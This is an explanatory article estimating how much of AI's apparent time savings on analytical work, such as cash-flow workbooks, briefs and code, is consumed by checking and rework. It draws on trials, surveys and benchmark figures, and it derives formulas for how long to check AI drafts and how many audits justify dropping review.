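# How much time AI saves on analytical work once checking is counted, and what bank model validation teaches about oversight

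## What do claims of AI time savings count and leave out?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now draft much of the analytical work done in offices, including research briefs, summaries of company filings, computer code and forecasting spreadsheets. Both the companies that sell these systems and independent researchers publish figures for how much time the systems save. Most of these figures compare the time a person would need to do a task by hand with the time it takes to get a draft from the AI system. But someone still has to check the draft and correct any errors before anyone should act on it.

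Checking matters a great deal when the work is a quantitative model, meaning a spreadsheet or program that turns data and assumptions into estimates. For example, the owner of a small factory might use a cash-flow forecast to find out whether she will need a bank loan next year. In a workbook with one column for each month, she enters expected sales, how long customers take to pay, wages, rent and tax. Formulas calculate each month's receipts and payments, add the difference to the opening balance and carry the result into the next month. If the lowest of the twelve closing balances is negative, she borrows enough to cover it. But suppose the formula for total payments leaves out the tax row. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, but every balance from the first tax payment onwards is too high, so she borrows too little.

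People in the AI industry also call systems like Claude "models", which can be confusing when such a system builds the workbook. Here, "model" means the workbook, and Claude is the AI system that wrote it. Methods for checking workbooks are much older than Claude, and bank supervisors in particular have long expected banks to have their models reviewed by people who did not build them.

### Where the minutes go

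Four things take up the time of a person who works with an AI system:

*time with AI = specifying + waiting + checking + rework*

The factory owner has to describe her business and the forecast she wants (specifying), let the system run (waiting), find out whether the workbook is right (checking), and repair or redo whatever is wrong (rework). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) adds up essentially these four times and compares the total with the time the task takes by hand. The apparent saving is the time by hand minus only the time the system needs for its draft. The net saving is the time the whole workflow takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI, when both run until the result is fit for use.

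Lijo imagines two analysts who each have to write a one-page brief using figures from three companies' filings, a job that would take 90 minutes without AI. One checks the AI draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes after 34 minutes, for a net saving of 56 minutes. Her colleague reads the draft, likes it and hands it over after six minutes. He seems to have saved 84 minutes, 50% more than she did, but his brief still has two wrong figures. These are escaped errors, meaning errors that remain when the work goes into use. His net saving isn't known yet, because the brief is not fit for use and whoever finds the errors later will spend time that his six minutes don't include.

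A worker who skips checking an AI draft saves the time spent on repairs as well as the time spent on checking, because she repairs only the errors she finds. Her expected repair time is the chance that the draft contains an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the minutes a repair takes. Suppose half of all drafts contain an error, a careful check catches nine in ten of those, and a repair takes twenty minutes. Repairs then average nine minutes a draft. Without a check they average zero, even though the drafts are just as bad. A study that times people without inspecting their finished work will therefore credit the careless ones with the largest time savings. Lijo recommends that researchers report both the share of by-hand working time that the AI workflow saves and the difference in how often the finished work contains an error. An auditor would determine the error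 rates for both workflows without knowing which one produced the work.

### Human work gets checked too

A fair estimate of the time saved subtracts only the extra minutes of checking and rework that AI drafts need compared with work done by hand, since a manager also looks over a junior analyst's forecast and sends it back when something is off.

Some researchers leave checking out of both the human and the AI times they compare. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that AI saves 94.4% of the time needed to code transcripts, which means labelling what each one contains. Human experts took 450 minutes on average to code 150 transcripts. Requesting the same analyses on KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform, takes up to ten seconds of clicking per transcript, or 25 minutes for all 150. The paper says it omits verification because both human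 and AI coding require it.

Leaving verification time out of both sides doesn't change the number of minutes saved if the AI system's codes and the experts' codes take equally long to verify. The figure of 425 minutes is too high if the AI system's codes take longer to verify, and too low if they take less time. The percentage saved changes even when verification times are equal. If verification takes two minutes a transcript for both, it adds 300 minutes to each side. The saving is still 425 minutes, but out of 750 rather than 450, so it falls from 94.4% to 57%. The 94.4% figure would be too low only if verifying the AI system's codes took less than an eighteenth of the time needed to verify the experts' codes. Leaving out verification will therefore nearly always make a large percentage saving look larger than it is.

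The time a job takes by hand is also hard to establish, because hardly anyone does the same job twice to time it. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the effort of reproducing published computing experiments by a factor of four to six. Its AI-assisted hours include reviewing code, fixing errors and asking the system to try again. But its hours by hand are what the researchers recalled of similar past work, and the paper cautions that the factor is not a measured speedup. Such recollections can be unreliable. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

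### An estimate from 100,000 conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) relies on the AI system's own estimates. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled 100,000 conversations from its chat service. It had Claude estimate how many hours each task would take a competent professional with the right skills, background and tools, and how many minutes the user spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude makes them about 80% faster. The speedup ranges from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. It is 80% for financial analysts' tasks, such as interpreting financial data.

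Nobody timed either side of the comparison. For the second question, Claude was told to allow for reviewing and for running code outside the conversation, but it had only the transcript to go on. If a user spent forty minutes afterwards tracing the formulas in a forecast, the transcript would not show it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot account for the time people spend outside their conversations, including on validating Claude's work, and that its estimates might therefore overstate current effects to some degree.

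The missing minutes could matter a lot. If the averages described one typical task, it would take 90 minutes by hand, including the professional's own checks, and 18 minutes with Claude. Another 18 minutes of checking and repair would reduce the saving from 80% to 60%, and an extra 36 would reduce it to 40%. These checking times are hypothetical, but the resulting savings are closer to what randomised trials have found. Anthropic lists trial results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and less than zero, and suggests that unseen refinement work or the older AI systems used in the trials may explain why its own estimate is higher.

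Anthropic tested Claude's guesses only for how long tasks take by hand. Rewording the question barely changed the answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, so the guesses are stable but not necessarily accurate. To check accuracy, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their hours. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), although it had only a title and a description for each. It did clearly worse, at 0.46 against 0.67, on a measure that also reflects how far apart the tasks are in length. Correlations are a weak test here, since guesses that were all exactly double the true times would still correlate perfectly with them. Claude tended to guess too high, especially for short tasks, which makes the time saved look larger than it is. Anthropic had no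 logged hours to compare with Claude's guesses for the time people spend working with it, which would include any checking.

Anthropic estimated from these savings that the AI systems of the day could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade if the whole economy adopted them. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) revisited this estimate two months later in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, acknowledging that the benefit shrinks if workers must validate AI output. They had Claude judge whether each conversation had achieved its task, then multiplied the saving on each kind of task by its success rate. Claude judged 67% of tasks successful in the chat service and 49% in requests sent by customers' own software. The implied gain fell to 1.2 points on the chat data and 1.0 on the software data.

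Scaling by the success rate corrects for failed tasks but not for time spent checking. At a success rate of 67%, a worker has to read all 100 drafts to find the 33 bad ones, and the adjustment leaves out the time spent reading the other 67. Appel and colleagues argue in a footnote that the scaling is reasonable if a task has several parts and workers give Claude only the parts it does well. This assumes that workers know which parts those are, but with an unfamiliar workbook they find that out by checking. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions, and published a first survey of users to help fill the gap. In the survey, 86% reported working faster, but this is the kind of impression that METR's participants got wrong.

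### Why a factor of 13 can be a small gain

In February 2026, METR's Amy Deng tried a method that comes closer to measuring the time people spend with AI. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced 5,305 transcripts in a month with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs with little supervision. Deng measured each person's time with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Another AI system then read condensed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. The estimated time by hand was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with AI, depending on the person.

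This count can miss checking in two ways. If a user reads code for half an hour without typing, the count may not include that time. The AI judge also had instructions to treat a task as successful if the user moved on to something else without complaint, but a user who never checked the work would do the same.

Deng calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain, mostly for other reasons. In most of the 34 cases with a human estimate to compare, the judge's estimate was longer than the human's. Staff are quicker at their own specialities than the generic engineer assumed in the judge's estimates. They also spend only part of the day in Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four gets 2.5 times as much done over the day. The bound is soft because a person might also gain from using AI elsewhere, such as in a chat window, though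 Deng doubts that these seven did.

The remaining reason is easy to overlook: people use AI for things they would never have done by hand.

In Deng's comparison sample, one staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 pieces of work without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. A later note from METR (2026) shows how such extra work affects the estimated gain. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer now makes eight code changes instead of four, and this new day's work would have taken twelve hours by hand, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures, but transcripts show only the new day. The gap widens as AI gets better at one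 kind of task. If a code change takes a fifth of the time it did by hand, the two figures are 67% and 200%.

According to the same note, Anthropic's estimate is probably too high for a related reason. People bring Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time, and the rest of their work in the same category may speed up far less. An analyst who builds twelve scenario workbooks because they take little effort to make, when one would have been enough, shows a very large saving on this kind of measure, even though she also has twelve workbooks to check.

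In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to 7,524 code changes in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. AI judges estimated that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, core contributors produced work that would have taken one person more than 24 hours without AI. The sample had 41 core contributors. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. The data show which days people contributed but not how many hours they worked, so they can't be used to measure time spent on checking.

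Estimates from late 2026 rely on workers' own reports. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 38,375 US adults and found that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more account for over half of all the reported hours saved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 412 employees at the software company JetBrains. That survey also asked about hours saved, but it was anonymous, so the researchers could not compare the hours a person claimed to have saved with that person's recorded work.

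## How much of the saved time goes on checking?

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with remembered and estimated times. Researchers set the tasks in advance, randomly choose which ones people may do with AI, and record how long each takes to finish. The recorded times include any checking and rework, with or without AI. METR has run two such trials, both with programmers rather than analysts.

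### Two trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source programs for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the AI systems Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer usually reviewed the finished change. The recorded time includes any corrections the first developer made at the reviewer's request, so it comes close to the time until the work is fit for use.

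Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. If AI saved them time on writing code, they lost more than that on other parts of the work.

Checking accounts for only part of the lost time. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. On the 44 AI tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a job takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, 9% is about 11 minutes, so the developers would still have been about 8% slower if reviewing and cleaning up had taken no time. They also spent time writing instructions, waiting for the AI system (about 4% of the total) and sitting idle.

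The 9% measures checking time only roughly. It includes repairs, which are rework, and probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately. A developer who runs an AI-written function to see whether it works is checking it, but those minutes would count as testing.

The developers often checked suggestions that they then rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI system's suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand. In the exit survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

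Lijo re-analysed the trial's public data and found that, after another person had reviewed their work, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections for tasks with AI and 9.7 minutes for tasks without. This time is the closest measure in the data of errors that developers missed in their own checks. The difference is consistent with AI drafts containing errors that are hard to spot, but it is not statistically significant. Lijo also shows that the average is a poor guide to individual tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

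How far these results apply to analytical work depends on how well the analyst already knows the work. The programs in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they had often done before, and developers found it most useful on unfamiliar ones. An analyst updating a large pricing workbook she has maintained for years is in much the same position. AI may save more time for the factory owner with her first cash-flow forecast, since the researchers say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. But she is also less likely than an experienced analyst to notice that a total leaves out the tax row.

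The AI systems in that trial are now well over a year old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

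The true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because the coin flip might rule AI out. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one task of that kind. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%, but the trial would record no saving if she left out the long task.

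METR thinks cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have added to the problem. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the AI ran. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up, and is changing the study's design.

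Trials with accountants would reveal more about spreadsheets. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes randomised tests in which some professionals use AI as they like while others have to stop and compare its reasoning with the source evidence. The paper predicts that the compulsory check will make answers more accurate but take extra time, although quicker access to the evidence might make up for that. Like Lijo, it recommends reporting accuracy and time separately. In a consulting experiment that Lijo re-analyses, people with AI were faster but more often wrong on a task chosen to be hard for AI.

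*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) compares the running times of eleven AI systems with estimates of how long auditors need for the same workpapers, the documents that record the work done in an audit. The estimates leave out review by a senior auditor and the rework that follows, so the comparison doesn't establish how much time checking takes. Auditors who looked at the AI systems' workpapers thought the lower-scoring ones would generally need more corrections and take longer to fix.

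### How a 90-fold speedup becomes 1.12

OpenAI has published separate figures for drafting, reviewing and redoing a wide range of office work. These can be used to calculate how much of the apparent saving goes on checking, though they don't come from people working with AI in their normal jobs.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks call for spreadsheets, presentations, reports and other files. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared the AI system's file with one made by a human professional, without knowing which was which. An appendix then estimates how much time a professional could save, using four quantities:

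- *H*, the time the task takes by hand, which averages 404 minutes
- *M*, the time the AI system takes to produce a draft, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5
- *R*, the time an expert takes to review the draft, which averages 109 minutes
- *w*, the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI system's file, 39% for GPT-5

Dividing 404 by 4.5 gives a raw speedup of 90. But in the simplest workflow in the appendix, the professional asks for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

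*M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes*

She saves 44 minutes out of 404, so she works 1.12 times as fast as before. The apparent saving was 399.5 minutes. Checking takes 109 of those minutes (27%) and redoing failed drafts takes 246 (62%), so together they use up 89% of the apparent saving.

She could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, and never do the task by hand. At a success rate of 39%, she would need 2.6 drafts on average, and each takes 113.5 minutes to produce and review. The total is 291 minutes, of which 280 are spent checking, and the speedup is 1.39.

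This second calculation assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later drafts to succeed more often, because the professional can adjust her instructions, and they expect later reviews to go faster. But some tasks are harder for the AI system, and on those she might review one bad draft after another.

| AI system | Experts prefer its file | Raw speedup | Speedup, one draft | Speedup, repeated drafts | Share of apparent saving consumed, one draft |
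|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 115% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 98% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% (with ties) | 90 (assumed) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 43% |

The speedups in the first four rows are those of Patwardhan and colleagues. The last column and the GPT-5.5 row follow from their formulas.

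GPT-4o produces drafts faster than any other system in the table, but a professional who tries it first takes longer than if she had worked without it. With these times, asking for one draft saves time only if more than about 28% of drafts are good enough to use. Below that rate, reviewing all the drafts takes more time than the good ones save.

Success rates have risen a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5. At 84.9%, with the other figures unchanged, the one-draft workflow takes about 174 minutes, a speedup of 2.3. Redoing failed drafts takes 61 minutes instead of 246, but checking still takes 109, so checking now takes longer than redoing.

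The 84.9% includes ties, whereas the GDPval appendix defines a success as a file that experts rate better than the human one. The difference may not matter much, because The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compares the 70.9%, which also includes ties, with 38.8% for GPT-5, close to the appendix's 39.0%.

Newer systems may also take longer to produce a draft. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, which could mean up to 37 minutes a task. OpenAI's figure can't include a 109-minute review, since the review alone would limit the speedup to 3.7. If GPT-5.5 also needed 37 minutes, its speedup would be just under 2, unless the professional did other work while waiting.

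OpenAI has since released stronger systems without publishing a comparable figure. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives only an Elo rating on a version of GDPval, not a share of wins against human professionals. *GPT-6 Astra* lists no GDPval score.

Even if every draft were good enough, the professional would still spend 113.5 minutes producing and reviewing it, and the speedup would be 3.6. To work ten times as fast, she would also have to cut her review from 109 minutes to 36.

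### What the GDPval calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a professional redoes every failed draft from scratch. Lijo drops this assumption and lets repairs take anywhere from no time to as long as a complete redo, which puts GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56.

Many of the losing drafts were usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and most of the others were "acceptable but subpar" or better than the human version. If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, she would redo about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%, and the speedup would be about 2.2.

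But a file that wins the comparison can still be wrong. The experts also judged style, format and appearance, so a well-formatted workbook with a faulty formula could beat a plain one with correct formulas. All the AI systems in the study sometimes invented data or miscalculated. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every draft that needs redoing, so it doesn't account for errors the reviewer misses. The researchers note that it ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

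The 109-minute review time is how long expert graders took to assess a task's files when they first saw them. Someone who had asked for the work might be quicker, because she would already know the task and have only one file to read. But graders only have to decide which file is better. Someone about to borrow money based on a forecast may want to trace each formula back to its inputs, which could take considerably longer.

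Two further simplifications make the speedup look too high. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average length of a task, but AI systems did better on tasks under two hours than on longer ones, so the tasks a professional has to redo are longer than average. The formula also leaves out the time she spends writing instructions, because the tasks came fully described. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

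The calculation also makes AI's speedup look smaller by leaving out any review of the human professional's file. If every finished file, human or AI, needed 109 minutes of review, the work would take 513 minutes without AI and about 426 with GPT-5. The speedup would be 1.20 instead of 1.12.

### What workers report

Surveys cover far more people than trials do, in their normal work. But they rely on workers' impressions, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

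In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the weekly hours workers spent on each of their main tasks, which is easier to answer than a question about time saved overall. The answers should also include time spent checking, if workers counted it as part of the task. People who had used AI in the previous week reported that their working time fell by 3.8% on average. About half reported almost no change, and a few said their work took longer. The largest reported fall was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis.

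Workers who reported saving more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people spent most of the saved time on leisure at work. They may be right, but rough guesses about hours and output would also push the correlation towards zero. The savings could still be real, since someone who does the same work in fewer hours saves time without producing more. But with a correlation this low, managers can't infer extra output from reported hours saved.

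Several software companies have asked about checking, and Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* summarises their results. In a survey by Foxit, which sells document software, executives said that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. The figures for other staff were 3.6 hours saved and 3 hours 50 minutes spent validating. On these figures, checking would take up 94% of the time saved for executives and 106% for other staff.

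These percentages depend on what people meant by time saved. An executive who says AI saves her 4.6 hours may already have subtracted the time she spends checking. In that case, her saving before checking was almost nine hours, and checking took about half of it. The survey figures alone don't show whether people subtracted checking time before they answered.

A survey by the accounting-software company Sage found that 48% of finance professionals spend 15 or more hours a week on verification and that 19% spend more than 30. But finance staff verified figures before they had AI, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of these hours AI added. Sage also asked, more usefully, how much of the productivity gain respondents had expected was taken up by finding out how an AI system had reached its conclusions, so that they could explain them to others. In response, 26% said more than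 a quarter and 22% said more than half.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimates that correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output offsets 37% of the time AI saves. This estimate mostly covers rework, so it can't be compared directly with Foxit's figures for validation. In a poll by Insightsoftware, another supplier of accounting software, most respondents reported saving between one and five hours a week. Checking AI output frequently created extra work for 20% of respondents and sometimes for 63%.

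All four companies have something to sell to people who worry about unreliable AI, which is a reason not to rely on their exact percentages. Sage's report, for instance, advises firms to treat the ability to explain an AI system's output as an "economic multiplier". The results may still be correct, and the burden of checking is familiar enough to have a name, as in Hale (2026), *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*.

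Surveys can also miss the checking that one worker leaves for another to do. Accounting Today cites a survey by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of 1,150 US employees said they had received AI-generated work in the previous month that looked good but was of little use. Some of it went from staff to their managers, whose time costs more.

### The range for different kinds of task

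Once checking is counted, the time savings are largest for short pieces of writing, where the writer can read the result quickly and easily see what she dislikes. In one writing trial in Lijo's comparison of published results, people took 40% less time with AI and got better grades. In another trial in the same comparison, physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI, though their reasoning improved.

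For self-contained office tasks like those in GDPval, the speedup is plausibly between 1.1 and 3.6 times. Checking and rework take up between a quarter and nine-tenths of the apparent saving. Current AI systems probably fall in the upper half of the speedup range because they fail less often than GPT-5 did, but this assumes that reviewers catch the remaining failures. The 12% that Korean workers reported for problem-solving and data analysis is much lower, probably in part because they used older systems, and only for part of the work.

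The results are least favourable when people use AI to change complicated work they already know well. In early 2025 the work took 19% longer with AI, and about a year later the estimated savings were 4% and 18%, both uncertain. The later figures are probably too low, for the reasons METR gives. They still suggest that an analyst should expect less help with a workbook she has maintained for years than with a new one.

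How long it takes to check a new workbook depends on how it is built. Suppose an accountant would take six hours to make the factory owner's forecast by hand, and an AI system drafts it in five minutes. If the same few formulas repeat across all twelve months and she can check the workbook in an hour, the work goes at most 5.5 times as fast. If the formulas change from month to month and checking takes three hours, the work goes less than twice as fast.

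## How much checking is worth doing?

The longer someone checks an AI draft, the more errors she finds, but she tends to find fewer with each extra minute. She should stop when another minute of her time is worth more than catching the errors she would probably find in it. To work out when that is, we need a way to compare minutes with errors.

### The break-even error cost

Lijo compares them by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that escape:

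*break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task*

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task after checking and rework, but three more errors escape per hundred tasks than when people work by hand. Over a hundred tasks, AI saves 1,800 minutes, so it breaks even if each extra error wastes 1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours. If an escaped error in a summary wastes 20 minutes of a colleague's time, AI is well worth using. But if an error in the factory owner's forecast means she spends two working days asking her bank for a bigger loan, she would be better off without AI.

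The ratio is only needed when there is a trade-off. If AI saves time and fewer errors escape, it is worth using whatever an error costs. If AI makes the work slower but more accurate, the rule is reversed, and AI is worth using only when an escaped error costs more than the break-even figure. Health economists use the same kind of ratio when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. Lijo prefers this ratio to a single score for time and quality because a wrong figure in a board memo does far more harm than a wrong colour on a slide, and users know best how much an error would cost them.

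The ratio can be very imprecise, because extra errors are often rare. If a study can only establish that between one and five extra errors escape per hundred tasks, and AI saves 18 minutes per task, the break-even loss per error could be anywhere from 360 to 1,800 minutes.

### Consultants with GPT-4

Few studies report both times and error rates, but the consulting experiment in Lijo's comparison does. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave 373 BCG consultants a business problem designed to be hard for GPT-4, OpenAI's best AI system in early 2023. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to give the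 wrong answer even when it had both the spreadsheet and the interview notes.

Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them chose the right brand. Those who had GPT-4 and a short training course in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point was about 47 minutes lost per extra wrong answer. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the training took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right, which puts their break-even point at about 49 minutes.

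The second figure is less certain than it looks. After adjusting for consultants' backgrounds and their speed on an earlier task without AI, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that consultants who used GPT-4 without training saved only 4.7 minutes, which lowers the break-even point to about 32 minutes. The same adjustment hardly changes the figure for the trained group.

A company that invests in the wrong brand will lose much more than the value of an hour of a consultant's time, so GPT-4 was not worth using on this task. Its users' wrong answers may also have been harder to catch. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Wrong recommendations scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale when written with GPT-4 than when written without it.

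We can't infer much from these results about how often consultants would go wrong with the much stronger AI systems of late 2026. Even in 2023, the results didn't apply to all consulting work. On a set of product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it both worked faster and got better grades.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar pair of figures from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays. For one clinician, AI cut the average time per case by 32%, but the share of cases read correctly fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. On these figures, AI would save time overall if each wrong reading lost less than about six times the time it takes to read one case unaided. But the clinician read only 38 cases, so the fall in accuracy amounts to two cases and could easily be chance.

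### When to stop checking

The break-even cost tells us whether AI pays with the checking people already do. Lijo also derives how much checking they should do. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *q*, the chance that a draft contains an error that matters
- *V*, the minutes spent checking
- *k*, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is present
- *R*, the minutes it takes to repair an error found in time
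- *c*, the minutes an escaped error costs later

Lijo assumes that a reviewer who has not yet found the error is equally likely to find it in any given minute, however long she has already looked. The chance that she finds an error that is present within *V* minutes is then

*1 − e^(−V/k)*

If *k* is five minutes, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

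Counting the time spent on checking, on repairs and on escaped errors, the expected cost of a draft is

*V + q × (1 − e^(−V/k)) × R + q × e^(−V/k) × c*

Another minute of checking adds one minute to this cost. The chance that it turns up an error is about *q × e^(−V/k) ÷ k*, and finding the error saves *c − R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore continue for as long as

*q × (c − R) × e^(−V/k) ÷ k > 1*

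Before she starts, *V* is zero and the left side is *q × (c − R) ÷ k*. If that is less than one, even the first minute isn't worth spending. Checking therefore pays only when the error rate is above

*threshold = k ÷ (c − R)*

Above the threshold, the best checking time is the one at which the two sides are equal:

*V = k × ln(q ÷ threshold)*

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while an error the reviewer misses wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. The table shows the results of the same formulas for other error rates.

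| Drafts with an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Expected cost per draft with best checking (minutes) | Expected cost per draft with no checking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 | 8.5 | 30.4 | 300 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5 | 18.3 | 60 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

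### Better AI systems first make work faster

A reviewer who follows the formula misses the same number of errors in each of the first four rows of the table. When an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, she spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking, and the finished work has as many errors as before. It has fewer only once the error rate falls below the threshold at which she stops checking.

Making drafts easier to check can improve both speed and quality. Suppose the factory owner's workbook uses the same formulas for every month, and this halves the time it takes to find an error. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 8, and the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking halves to about 0.42%.

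Higher stakes justify more checking, but not in proportion. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the reviewer should check for 24 minutes instead of 12.

The formula also shows how underestimating an AI system's error rate can waste time. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. She checks each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5% of her drafts go into use with an error instead of 0.85%. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, partly because she makes fewer repairs, but the extra errors add about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes a draft.

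If she makes the opposite mistake and thinks every draft contains an error, she checks for about 24 minutes. That is nearly 12 minutes too long, but the extra checking catches more errors, so she loses only 7 minutes overall. In general, if the true error rate is *m* times what she believes, and she still does some checking, she loses *k × (m − 1 − ln m)* minutes a draft. Someone unsure how far to trust an AI system should therefore lean towards checking too much.

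### How many clean drafts justify dropping review

People can stop checking an AI system's drafts only if its error rate is below the threshold, and they can only find that out by auditing drafts. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of auditing *n* drafts and finding no errors is *(1 − q)^n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, they need this chance to be at most 5% when *q* is 0.85%, which means auditing 352 drafts without finding an error. Lijo approximates the required number of audits as three divided by the threshold.

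These audits have to be more thorough than normal checking, since a 12-minute check in this example misses about 8% of errors. A good AI system can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only about a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. After a single error, reaching the same level of confidence takes roughly 560 audits in total.

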